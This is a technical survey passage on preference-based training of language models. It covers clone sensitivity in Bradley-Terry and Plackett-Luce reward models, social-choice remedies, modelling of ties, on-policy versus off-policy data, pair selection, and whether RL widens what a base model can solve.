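*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, tests the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) on guesses at a person's favourite pet. Suppose half of all people like dogs best and half like cats, so that "dog" and "cat" are each chosen half the time. Adding "feline" should only divide the cat lovers, leaving 50% for "dog" and 25% each for "cat" and "feline". But a model that satisfies IIA and gives all three words the same score predicts a third for each, so adding a synonym for "cat" lowers the predicted share of "dog" from a half to a third.

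The same thing happens with the answers about the sky. When the list is A, C and D, the Plackett-Luce model gives the clear answer A a probability of 0.67 of being chosen first, the vague answer C 0.24 and the wrong answer D 0.09. Adding B, which differs from A by one word and offers the judge nothing new, cuts C's probability from 0.24 to 0.15 and raises the combined probability of the clear answers from 0.67 to 0.80.

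The Plackett-Luce model is equivalent to a judge who adds an independent random bonus to each response's score and picks the highest total. Adding B to the list gives the clear explanation two draws of this bonus instead of one. A real judge in the mood for a short, vague answer would want it just as much whether or not B was on the list.

### Picking the best of three or more

Xu and colleagues show that near-copies can reverse the ranking a reward model learns. Suppose 60% of people prefer one idea, 40% prefer another, and nobody cares how either is worded. Each person picks the best response from a list with two versions of the majority's idea and one of the minority's. The majority splits evenly between its two versions, so the three responses get 30%, 30% and 40%. A reward model trained with the softmax loss on the winner can match these shares only by scoring the minority's idea higher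 by log(4/3), or about 0.29. If the list had one version of each idea, the shares would be 60% and 40%, and the model would correctly score the majority's idea higher by log(3/2), or about 0.41.

In general, let $p$ be the share of people who prefer the majority's idea, $\zeta$ the probability that the reference model expresses that idea, and $K$ the length of the list. With unlimited data, the minority's idea gets the higher reward when

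$$p < F(\zeta) = \frac{\zeta - \zeta^K}{1 - \zeta^K - (1-\zeta)^K}.$$

$F(\zeta)$ is the share of responses that express the majority's idea, averaged over lists that contain both ideas. Under IIA, if the two ideas were equally good, the majority's idea would win in proportion to its share of the list. When it wins less often than that, the reward model scores it lower than the other idea.

For pairs, $F$ is always 0.5, so the majority's idea always wins. If the reference model expresses that idea 80% of the time, $F$ is 0.60 for lists of three, 0.66 for lists of four and 0.77 for lists of nine. A 60% majority therefore loses when lists have four or more responses. This failure is more likely when the reference model already favours the popular idea, because the lists then contain more versions of it.

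In the simulations, policies trained on longer lists almost always expressed the minority's idea. This extreme result depends on letting the KL penalty fade as the dataset grows. With a fixed penalty of $\beta = 1$, a reward gap of log(4/3) would only lower the majority idea's probability from 80% to 75%. That shift is still in the wrong direction, and listwise DPO has the same problem because it fits the same model of choice.

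Extra copies of an idea lower its fitted reward when people only pick a winner, but raise it when they rank the whole list. If the same people rank all three responses and order equivalent ones at random, the best-fitting Plackett-Luce rewards put the majority's idea ahead by log 2, which is too much. An idea with two versions on the list would come out ahead even if only 45% of people preferred it.

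Xu and colleagues also tested the effect on a real reward model, using the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to answer briefly, while GPT-4 tended to add information. GPT-4 also served as a simulated annotator, with a preference for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70%. It chose a GPT-4 response about 70% of the time, whether the list had two responses or four.

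They then trained reward models built on PaLM 2 XXS, a small Google model, on 800 lists. When each list had one response from each source, the reward model predicted about 70% of choices in new pairs, roughly the best possible with such an annotator. When each list had one response from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, accuracy fell below 50%. The reward model tended to score GPT-3.5's responses higher because the single GPT-3.5 response won 30% of the time, while each GPT-4 response won about 23%.

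The experiment used one main prompt, simulated annotators and deliberately lopsided lists. It shows that the failure can occur in a practical reward model, but not how often ordinary data would cause it.

### Ideas with many wordings

Methods that use a response's raw probability as its score have a related problem, even with pairs. Suppose the majority's idea has 10 possible wordings and the minority's idea has $m$, all equally likely within each idea. People choose the majority's idea in 60% of pairs. To match this, a method that treats log-probability as reward makes each wording of the majority's idea 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the minority's. The total probability of the majority's idea is then

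$$\frac{10 \times 1.5}{10 \times 1.5 + m} = \frac{15}{15 + m}.$$

With $m = 10$ this is 60%, as it should be for a policy meant to reflect the population. With $m = 100$ it is 13%, although nobody's preferences have changed. Xu and colleagues prove that the probability of the majority's idea approaches zero as $m$ grows, both for SLiC and for inclusive learning, a method meant to reproduce the diversity of people's preferences.

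They expect this to favour long responses, since an idea that takes a thousand words has far more possible wordings than one that takes ten. This is compatible with the earlier point that raw log-probability seems to put long responses at a disadvantage. The loss raises the probability of each long wording until it is comparable to that of a short one, and the long wordings together then take most of the probability. DPO largely avoids favouring long responses in this way because it divides by the reference model's probability, which is already spread over the different wordings.

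### Pairs and the Borda count

To address the trouble with longer lists, Xu and colleagues suggest splitting each choice from a list into several pairwise choices, though they warn that this may have other flaws. In their own example, splitting fails if the record shows only the winner, because each pair then consists of the winner and one loser. The minority's response beats a given version of the majority's idea in 40 cases and loses to it in 30, which gives the same wrong gap of log(4/3). Splitting works here if people rank the whole list, as Ouyang and colleagues' labellers did, or judge each pair separately.

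Even separate judgements of pairs don't remove the influence of near-copies when people have different tastes. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain this through the Borda count, a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. For a response $y$, the Borda score is its average chance of beating a response $z$ drawn at random from the candidate pool:

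$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[P(y \succ z)\big].$$

With unlimited comparisons and a reward model free to give each response any score, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses in exactly this order. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each reward is zero, which gives

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big].$$

The right-hand side rises with $r(y)$, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward. The optimal policy's implicit rewards follow the same order.

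The Borda count favours responses that do reasonably well against everything over responses with passionate supporters and opponents. Halpern and colleagues mention the classic complaint that it rewards blandness. The count also depends on which responses are in the pool, so a response that usually beats a particular rival gains whenever someone adds another copy of that rival. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this sensitivity to copies among the voting problems that also apply to alignment.

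Copies are common because language models concentrate their probability on a few kinds of answer. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of versions of an answer in the pool reflects sampling and filtering as much as anyone's preferences.

### When one more copy changes the winner

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard pairwise estimator isn't robust to near-copies. They call a method robust if adding a response sufficiently close to an existing one gives the two nearly equal rewards and barely changes any other reward. Their counterexample has three groups of people. Its pattern of tastes matches that of their later experiment on descriptions of Paris, so the three responses can be called romance, art and food:

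- 40% prefer romance to art and art to food.
- 30% prefer food to romance and romance to art.
- 30% prefer art to food and food to romance.

Each person's preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model in which a response beats the one ranked just below it about 91% of the time. The table shows each response's average win rate across the whole population, including a comparison with itself that counts as 50%.

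| Response | Against romance | Against art | Against food | Average | Average after copying food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | 50% | 64% | 45% | 53% | 51% |
| Art | 36% | 50% | 64% | 50% | 53% |
| Food | 55% | 36% | 50% | 47% | 48% |

At first romance has the highest reward. Art usually beats food, while romance narrowly loses to it, so adding an exact copy of food moves art into first place. The observed win rates match the true ones exactly, so more data would not help. The failure requires people to disagree. If everyone followed the same Bradley-Terry model, the pairwise fit would recover the right reward differences however many copies the pool contained.

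A developer can find exact copies and merge them. Near-copies are harder to merge, because any cut-off for similarity would treat two responses just on either side of it very differently. Procaccia and colleagues instead weight each response by how unusual it is. They represent responses as points in space and give each one a weight $w(y)$, equal to the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the pool. The loss multiplies each comparison by the weights of both responses:

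$$-\sum_{y, z} w(y)\, w(z)\, P(y \succ z) \log \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big),$$

plus a weighted penalty on large rewards. On a square with responses at three corners, the weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. A fourth response placed close to one of the outer two leaves the pair with a combined weight of 0.42 and the others with 0.34 and 0.24. In the example above, splitting food's weight equally between its two copies would restore the original averages of 53%, 50% and 47%. Procaccia and colleagues prove that their weighted estimator is robust, provided that similar responses have similar value to every reader.

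An experiment with the prompt "Describe Paris" illustrates the problem. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions focused on food, art or romance and also simulated the three groups of annotators. A second dataset added descriptions focused on restaurants, which were near-copies of the food descriptions. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons. With the standard method, romance had the highest average reward in the first dataset and art in the second. With weighting, the average rewards barely changed between datasets, and romance had the highest in both.

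The case study confirms the theory, but it was designed to expose the weakness. Procaccia and colleagues say that ordinary answers to "Describe Paris" may not fall into such separate categories, and that their result doesn't show how common the problem is. The weights also depend on how the space of possible responses is defined. Procaccia's team first used a cube of embedding vectors, the lists of numbers that represent each text's content, though many points in it would not correspond to sensible answers. A narrower space gave similar results.

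### Maximal lotteries

Another remedy is to replace the single reward with a direct comparison of policies. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, propose a voting rule that returns a probability distribution, or lottery, over responses. Let $M_{yz}$ be the share of people who prefer $y$ to $z$ minus the share who prefer $z$ to $y$. A lottery $\pi$ is maximal if

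$$\sum_{y,z} \pi(y)\, M_{yz}\, \pi'(z) \geq 0 \quad \text{for every other lottery } \pi'.$$

On average, responses drawn from $\pi$ do at least as well in pairwise votes as responses drawn from any other distribution. If one response beats every other by majority, the maximal lottery always returns it. In the Paris example, where the majorities form a cycle, the lottery gives romance and food 42% each and art 15%. Adding a copy of the food response only splits its 42% between the two copies.

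Maura-Rivero and colleagues compared standard training with the maximal lottery method on a question about favourite colours, using Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. In the simulated population, two fifths ranked red first, green second and blue third, and three fifths ranked blue first, red second and green third. With only red and blue as options, both methods learned to answer blue, the majority's choice. When green was added, standard training gave almost all the probability to red, while the maximal lottery method still answered blue. Red and green are different colours, but social choice theory counts them as clones here because everyone ranks green directly below red. When the population's preferences formed a cycle, the lottery method returned each colour about a third of the time, and standard training settled on one of them.

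IIA has two meanings, which is why Xu and colleagues can say that standard methods assume it while Maura-Rivero and colleagues say that the same methods violate it. Luce's IIA concerns how one choice model spreads probability over different lists, and Bradley-Terry rewards satisfy it by construction. The economist Kenneth Arrow's version requires society's choice between red and blue to depend only on how each person ranks those two. Standard training violates this version, since adding green changes the winner even though nobody has changed their ranking of red and blue.

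The colour experiment had three one-word answers and a table of how many voters preferred each answer to each of the others. For long texts, a developer would have to estimate these preferences with a model, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues call this the central difficulty.

A simpler change, which many developers already make, is to replace split votes with the majority's label before training. Halpern and colleagues show that the reward then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. This would keep blue on top in the colour example. In the Paris example, though, romance, art and food each win one contest. Adding a copy of food gives art a second win, so the copy still decides the winner.

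*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites the more reassuring result that standard training respects majority winners if a single evaluator labels each comparison. That condition is closer to real data than the colour experiment, which used hundreds of simulated votes per pair. But the result doesn't apply when majority preferences form a cycle that leaves no majority winner.

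### Ties between equals

A response and its copy should tie, but most preference datasets don't allow ties, so training treats a forced choice between equally good responses as a real preference. These choices would cancel out if many people judged the same pair, but each pair usually gets only one label. Training on pairs of very similar responses can also lower the probability of both.

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adds ties to the choice model. One version uses the Rao-Kupper model, in which a response must lead by a threshold to win reliably. If $d$ is the difference between the implicit rewards of two responses and $\alpha > 0$ is the threshold,

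$$P(\text{first wins}) = \sigma(d - \alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = (e^{2\alpha} - 1)\,\sigma(d - \alpha)\,\sigma(-d - \alpha).$$

With $\alpha = \log 2$, two equal responses each have a one-in-three chance of winning, and they tie a third of the time. If the first scores 3 higher, it wins 91% of the time and ties 7% of the time. Training on a tied pair moves $d$ towards zero, whereas a forced choice moves it away. Modelling ties only helps if annotators can record them.

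Reward models face the same issue when a question has several correct answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, includes 102 such prompts, for example "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one and the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among correct ones. A model that scored red 3, green 1 and brown 0.5 would meet the first condition but not the second, because red and green are further apart than green and brown.

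The spread matters because training amplifies it. At $\beta = 0.5$, the two-point gap between red and green would multiply the reference model's odds of red over green by about 55. Users would almost never see green, though it is just as correct.

The leading reward models in mid-2025 scored very differently on these prompts. An 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork had the best overall score on the benchmark, 84.1 out of 100, and scored 81.2 on ties. A 4-billion-parameter model from the same series scored 67.4 on ties, while LMUnit, a 70-billion-parameter judge from Contextual AI, scored 90.6.

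Later studies have tended to leave these prompts out. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) excludes them because they don't fit a test with one best answer. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) also excludes them and counts any tie for first place as an error. Counting ties as errors is reasonable when only one answer is correct, but it favours judges that never produce ties.

How often a judge gives ties depends heavily on its rating scale. *IdeaReward* (2026), a benchmark for judging research ideas, compared 21 judges that score one idea at a time. Language models restricted to whole-number ratings often gave equal scores in more than 40–60% of comparisons. Reward models with decimal scores tied far less, and the benchmark's own models tied in about 1% of comparisons or fewer. *IdeaReward* treats fewer ties as better, but a low tie rate shows better judgement only if the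 extra distinctions are correct, since decimal scores separate equally good ideas as readily as unequal ones.

### Training on uncertain rankings

Developers can also accept that some rankings are wrong and make training less sensitive to them. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, assume that a fraction $\rho$ of the probability behind each recorded ranking may belong to other rankings. They minimise the Plackett-Luce loss in the worst case:

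$$(1-\rho)\,\ell_{\text{PL}}(\text{recorded ranking}) + \rho\,\ell_{\text{PL}}(\text{worst ranking}).$$

The worst ranking is the reverse of the policy's own order, so finding it doesn't require checking all $K!$ orders. In the running example from the previous section, the scores of A, C and D are 0, 1 and −2, so the worst ranking is D, A, C. Its loss is 4.66, compared with 1.40 for the judge's ranking. At $\rho = 0.05$ the combined loss is 1.56.

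The second term grows as the policy separates its scores, so it limits how confident the policy can become. For a single pair at $\rho = 0.05$, the loss is lowest when the preferred response leads by log 19, or about 2.9, whereas the ordinary loss keeps falling as the lead widens. The limit is the same for a near-tie and a clear win because $\rho$ doesn't depend on the responses, so the method reduces confidence in every ranking without identifying which responses are equally good.

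Wu and colleagues tested it on UltraFeedback, a dataset with four responses per prompt, after damaging the training rankings. In one test they swapped the two adjacent responses with the closest quality scores. In another they moved a lower-ranked response to first place. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, measured by Kendall's τ against the undamaged rankings. τ is 1 when two rankings have the same order, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

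| Training rankings | DPO | Plackett-Luce | Robust, ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 |
| Closest pair swapped in 40% of lists | 0.291 | 0.348 | 0.356 |
| Closest pair swapped in every list | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 |
| Wrong response first in 40% of lists | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 |
| Wrong response first in every list | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 |

The robust loss helped most when every list had the wrong winner. For near-ties its advantage was only 0.005 to 0.008, and at $\rho = 0.10$ it did worse than the ordinary Plackett-Luce loss in every row. Swapping near-ties did limited damage to begin with, even when it affected every list.

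In a separate test, the policy generated its own responses during training and a reward model ranked them. GPT-4 preferred the trained Qwen3-8B's answer to the dataset's preferred one 25.0% of the time after training on pairs and 23.8% after training on lists of four. With caution built into the loss ($\rho = 0.05$), these rates rose to 27.7% and 28.9%. Most of the improvement came from this change to the loss, since lists of four did only 1.2 points better than pairs even then.

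### What makes two responses different

These remedies define a copy in different ways. Software can compare the wording of two responses, an embedding can compare their meaning, and annotators can show whether the same readers like both. The three tests often give different results.

| Pair | Wording | Meaning | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "far more" and "much more" | nearly the same | the same | indifferent |
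| "cat" and "feline" | different | the same | cat lovers like both |
| "red" and "green" as rainbow colours | different | different | accept either |
| "dog" and "cat" as favourite pets | different | different | divided |
| "safe in pregnancy" and "not safe in pregnancy" | nearly the same | opposite | need the true one |

Similar wording is a poor guide to whether two responses are near-copies, since one added "not" can turn good medical advice about pregnancy into dangerous advice. Distance between embeddings works better for paraphrases, but the proof for the weighted estimator assumes that nearby responses have nearly the same value to each reader. If the two versions of the pregnancy advice lie close together in the embedding, the method will reduce the weight of both and may treat them as repeats even though they differ in a vital way.

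When the same people like two responses, adding one takes votes mainly from the other, which violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Predicting choices therefore depends on whether the two responses appeal to the same people. Judging the variety of a model's answers also depends on what the responses mean. If a prompt asks for any color, "red" and "green" are equally correct, but a policy that could only say "red" would offer less variety than one that could say both.

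An even split between two responses doesn't show whether they are near-copies. Annotators would split evenly between "cat" and "feline" because they have no preference, and between "dog" and "cat" because they disagree. A dataset of forced choices records 50% in both cases. Letting annotators declare a tie would distinguish the two cases, as would recording who made each choice and checking whether the same people prefer both responses to a third.

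## Where the candidates come from

A pair of responses can make a poor comparison if the policy would almost never produce one of them, even if their content is very different. In the best-of-N example, the toy model gives the nonsense answer E once in 1,000 draws. The DPO loss at the start of training is 0.69 on every pair, however rare the responses are. On the pair in which A beats E, a policy with $\beta = 1$ can lower the loss to 0.05 by making E 20 times rarer. Users would then see nonsense once in 20,000 answers instead of once in 1,000, and almost nothing else would change.

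To reach the same loss on the pair in which A beats C, the policy has to raise the odds of A to C from 1:5 to 4:1. If their combined probability stays at 0.60, A rises from 0.10 to 0.48 and C falls from 0.50 to 0.12. Both pairs then have the same training loss, but only the second makes a real difference to users.

The preferred response can also be the rare one. If the policy has a one in a billion chance of giving an expert's answer, making that answer 20 times likelier lowers the loss as much as it would for a common answer, but users will still almost never see it. Such a pair is useful only if the change carries over to similar responses that the policy does give. Every long response has a tiny probability, so whether the policy could realistically give a candidate depends on how often it gives answers of that kind, not on the probability of the exact wording.

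### Four sources of candidates

Researchers call responses on-policy if they come from the model being trained and off-policy if they come from elsewhere. Some papers, including *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025), also count samples from the reference model as on-policy.

Responses sampled from the current policy include both mistakes it makes now and better answers it can already give. As the policy changes, developers have to keep generating and judging new responses.

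Samples from the reference model take less compute because developers draw them only once, but they stop matching the policy's outputs as it trains. The toy reference model gives the wrong answer D 30% of the time, while the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.5$ gives it 2% of the time. By the end of training, 30% of the candidates in a fixed pool would still be D, even though the policy would rarely give that answer.

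Other models can supply answers that the policy would rarely or never generate. But if both responses in a pair are of this kind, the policy may learn which of them is better and little about the responses it usually generates.

Human writers can also supply answers beyond the policy's reach, usually as the preferred responses. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, analyse what happens when the preferred responses are fixed, whether they come from people or a stronger model, and the rejected ones come from the current policy. When $\beta$ is small, DPO pushes each preferred response up and each rejected one down with nearly equal force. The downward pushes cancel on average, because the policy's probabilities always add up to 1:

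$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = 0.$$

The remaining objective is roughly supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, plus a small penalty for leaving the reference model, so with a pool of this kind the model mostly learns to imitate those responses. Pan and colleagues tested this on the version of Tülu 3 8B whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 12.7% to 37.6% with this form of DPO, and to 35.8% with plain fine-tuning on the same preferred responses.

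### On-policy and off-policy pools compared

In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models with DPO for two rounds and tried every combination of on-policy and off-policy response pools. The off-policy responses came from UltraFeedback, which draws on many models. The same preference model labelled both pools. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

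| Pools used | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Off-policy | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| On-policy | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Off-policy twice | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| On-policy, then off-policy | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| On-policy twice | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

Llama 3, which Meta had already trained on preferences, always gained more from its own responses than from those of other models. Zephyr, which had only had supervised fine-tuning, did best when it learned first from other models' responses and then from its own. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, hardly improved with either kind of response.

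Sun and colleagues suggest a test for choosing a pool. For each prompt, a judge compares two of the policy's own responses with two from the off-policy pool. Developers should train on the policy's responses if they win most of these comparisons, and on the off-policy pool otherwise. Llama 3's responses won 62% of the time at the start, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%. With two further models, the test picked the better pool from 14 of 15 starting points, although for the weakest models the pools often differed by a point or less.

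Another experiment by Sun and colleagues suggests that a policy does not always learn more from better responses. They trained Zephyr on responses from Llama 3, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. In the first round, the Llama 3 responses added 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 from UltraFeedback. In a second round, after one on UltraFeedback, the Llama 3 responses added 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 from UltraFeedback. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model needs variety at first and quality later.

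In that second round, Zephyr's own responses added 12.5 points, more than Llama 3's did. Quality alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since Zephyr had a lower win rate (20.8%) than Llama 3 (24.6%). Zephyr seems to have benefited from training on its own mistakes.

Other experiments also find that the better source of candidates depends on the model. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), Mistral's base model learned more from pairs written by the much stronger Qwen2.5 72B than from its own, while the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B learned more from their own. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) reports better results with on-policy data for all the training methods it compared.

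Which kind of pool works better also depends on the task. Li and Khashabi trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each kind and compared the results by type of prompt. On-policy training scored 5.7 points higher in mathematics and 7.0 higher in coding, but 2.9 lower in creative writing and 3.3 lower in personal recommendations. Each category covers only part of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, so the smaller differences are uncertain. Overall, the two pools performed almost equally, and an even mixture beat both with the same number of pairs.

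| Pool | Tülu 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5% | 24.4% |
| Off-policy | 14.2% | 27.9% |
| On-policy | 15.2% | 27.3% |
| Half of each | 20.6% | 29.4% |

Li and Khashabi tested whether more varied samples from the model itself could match the mixture. Raising the temperature from 1 to 3 lowered the win rate from 26.9% to 26.2%, and prompting the model for deliberately different answers lowered it to 21.4%. The extra variety consisted largely of worse answers. UltraFeedback's advantage is that its variety doesn't depend on one model's unlikely outputs.

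Even a small share of on-policy data can help. When Pan and colleagues mixed in 10% on-policy data, using the policy's samples as rejected responses, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%. A 20% share did no better. When the preferred responses were poor, the same change raised the win rate only from 25.8% to 27.7%.

### Choosing pairs from a pool

A common recipe samples about five responses per prompt, scores them with a reward model and trains on the best and worst. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that sampling more responses helps only up to a point, even though a larger pool should give a better winner. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the length-adjusted win rate was 23.8% before training, 31.9% with two samples per prompt, 45.2% with five and 46.9% with 20. It then fell to 43.0% with 60 samples and 42.0% with 400.

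To find out why, they drew 200 responses per prompt and calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the rewards. They picked the responses with the lowest and highest rewards and the ones closest to $\mu - 2\sigma$, $\mu - \sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu + \sigma$ and $\mu + 2\sigma$. These seven positions give 21 possible pairs. Training four models on each kind of pair produced 84 policies.

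The best pairs generally combined a response near the top with a rejected one at $\mu - 2\sigma$. A repeat with 400 samples on Llama 3 8B Instruct gave the same pattern:

| Rejected response | Preferred: highest score | Preferred: μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| μ − σ | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| μ | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| μ + σ | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4% | |

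The model learns little from pairs that are too close together, as the bottom rows show. The drop in the top row is more surprising. If rewards follow a bell curve, the worst of 400 responses is about three standard deviations below the mean, only one below $\mu - 2\sigma$, yet using it lowers performance by seven points or more. The highest-scoring response works well when paired with a less extreme one, so the drop comes from using the lowest-scoring response.

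Xiao and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, because pairs of the best and worst responses gave the lowest training loss but not the best policy. This fits the example of the nonsense answer, since the worst of 400 responses is a failure that users would rarely see and that a model can easily learn to avoid.

Choosing a rejected response that scores exactly $\mu - 2\sigma$ seems less important than the paper suggests. With the highest-scoring response as the winner, rejecting an average response did almost as well, and the difference of 0.9 points is within the margin of error. The paper's practical recipe also supports this. It prefers the best of all the samples and rejects the worst of five random ones, which on a bell curve lies on average only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean.

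With this recipe, all four models improved as the pool grew from five samples to 100, and all but Llama 3 8B Instruct continued to improve up to 200. The extra samples may not be worth the computation, though. Meng, Xia and Chen had already reported a 48.2% win rate for DPO on Llama 3 8B Instruct with five samples per prompt, less than a percentage point below the 49.1% that Xiao and colleagues reached with 400.

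Pan and colleagues also found that the choice of preferred response matters more than the choice of rejected one. They used a reward model to sort five responses per prompt into tiers. When the worst response was always rejected, preferring the best response instead of the second-worst raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the best response was always preferred, rejecting the second-best instead of the worst lowered the win rate only from 36.5% to 33.6%. Rejecting the worst response did no harm here, probably because the worst of five is rarely an outlier.

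Improving the preferred response also widens the gap between the two responses, so Pan and colleagues tested the gap separately. Nearly halving the gap while keeping the same preferred responses lowered performance by only 1.4 points. Improving the preferred responses while keeping the gap roughly constant raised it by 7.1 to 8.7 points.

Their theory explains some of this. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of preferred responses and $\pi_l$ that of rejected ones. If the two responses in each pair are independent draws, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

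$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Only the ratio of the preferred to the rejected response distribution matters, so changing the rejected responses has little effect where preferred responses are rare. If the rejected responses come from the reference model and $\beta = 1$, the policy reproduces $\pi_w$, the distribution of preferred responses.

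The policy can give good answers more often than they appear in its training data, so the preferred responses limit its quality less strictly than Pan and colleagues infer. Suppose each preferred response in the toy example is the better of two samples and each rejected one is a separate draw from the reference model. The preferred responses are then clear 36% of the time. The policy matches this figure at $\beta = 1$ and gives a clear answer 51% of the time at $\beta = 0.5$. However, the loss does not directly push the policy towards an answer better than any in the pool.

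### Comparisons across prompts

All these methods compare responses to the same prompt, because the term $\beta \log Z(x)$ in the DPO derivation then cancels. People can also compare responses to different prompts. For example, someone might reasonably say that one summary represents its article better than another summary represents a different article.

Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, train on such judgements. Their method, joint preference optimisation (JPO), replaces the probability of a response given its prompt with the joint probability of both, $\pi(x, y) = \pi(x)\,\pi(y \mid x)$:

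$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x_w, y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_w, y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x_l, y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_l, y_l)}\right).$$

If the policy is a joint distribution over prompts and responses, the same constant $Z$ applies to every prompt-response pair, so it cancels even when the prompts differ. When the prompts are the same, $\pi(x)$ also cancels, and the loss is the ordinary DPO loss.

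Comparing responses to different prompts can provide information that comparing responses to the same prompt misses. People may have rejected two responses in their original pairs, yet clearly prefer one to the other as an answer to its own prompt. Developers also need only one response per prompt, which helps in languages where data are scarce.

Comparing responses across prompts is somewhat harder than comparing responses to the same prompt. For summaries, two annotators agreed on 69% of same-prompt comparisons and 62% of comparisons across prompts. For helpful dialogue, they agreed on 70.1% and 68.8%. Bansal and colleagues report that Mistral 7B trained with their method had win rates 5.2 points higher than with DPO for summaries and 3.3 points higher for dialogue.

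Unlike ordinary DPO, this loss can be reduced without changing the policy's responses. At $\beta = 1$, the policy could reduce it to 0.05 just by making the preferred prompt 20 times more likely, which would be useless because users write the prompts. The measured gains suggest that this doesn't happen on a large scale, but part of each training step may still go into predicting prompts.

### Are good responses already within reach?

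A base model, which has only been pre-trained, can get surprisingly far towards imitating an aligned model when its prompt includes example answers. So for many everyday requests, alignment seems to bring out answers that the base model could already give.

The sharpest dispute about reach concerns reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where a program can check each answer. Researchers measure reach with pass@k (also called recall at N), the share of problems solved at least once in $k$ samples.

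In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, $k$, grew to tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at $k = 128$.

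A simple case shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves each problem on 5% of attempts, and training produces a model that always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. The trained model scores 60% however many attempts $k$ it gets. The base model scores 5% with one attempt and 99.9% with 128.

Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems. The base model had reached the right answer on 25 problems, and for 24 of them at least one sample had sound reasoning. They also found that the trained models' solutions already lay within the base models' output distributions. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, could let a model solve problems it couldn't solve before.

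More recent evidence supports part of this account. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B got wrong with greedy decoding before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved 23.5% of them with one random sample, 78% with eight and all 29 with 64. Much of the gain from short training came from learning the required answer format. But over another 2,000 training steps, accuracy under lenient marking rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which the paper describes as a real gain in reasoning.

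By contrast, *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that Qwen3 4B failed all 100 test problems from a family of programming puzzles called Manufactoria-HAS, with 128 attempts at each, but solved them all after reinforcement learning in stages. Given the 12,800 initial failures, the model's average success rate before training was almost certainly below one in 4,000, though not necessarily zero. Best-of-N with any ordinary number of samples would have had little chance of finding a solution. The paper also cites ProRL, a prolonged form of reinforcement learning that expanded the range of letter puzzles a model could solve, where the base model had done poorly.

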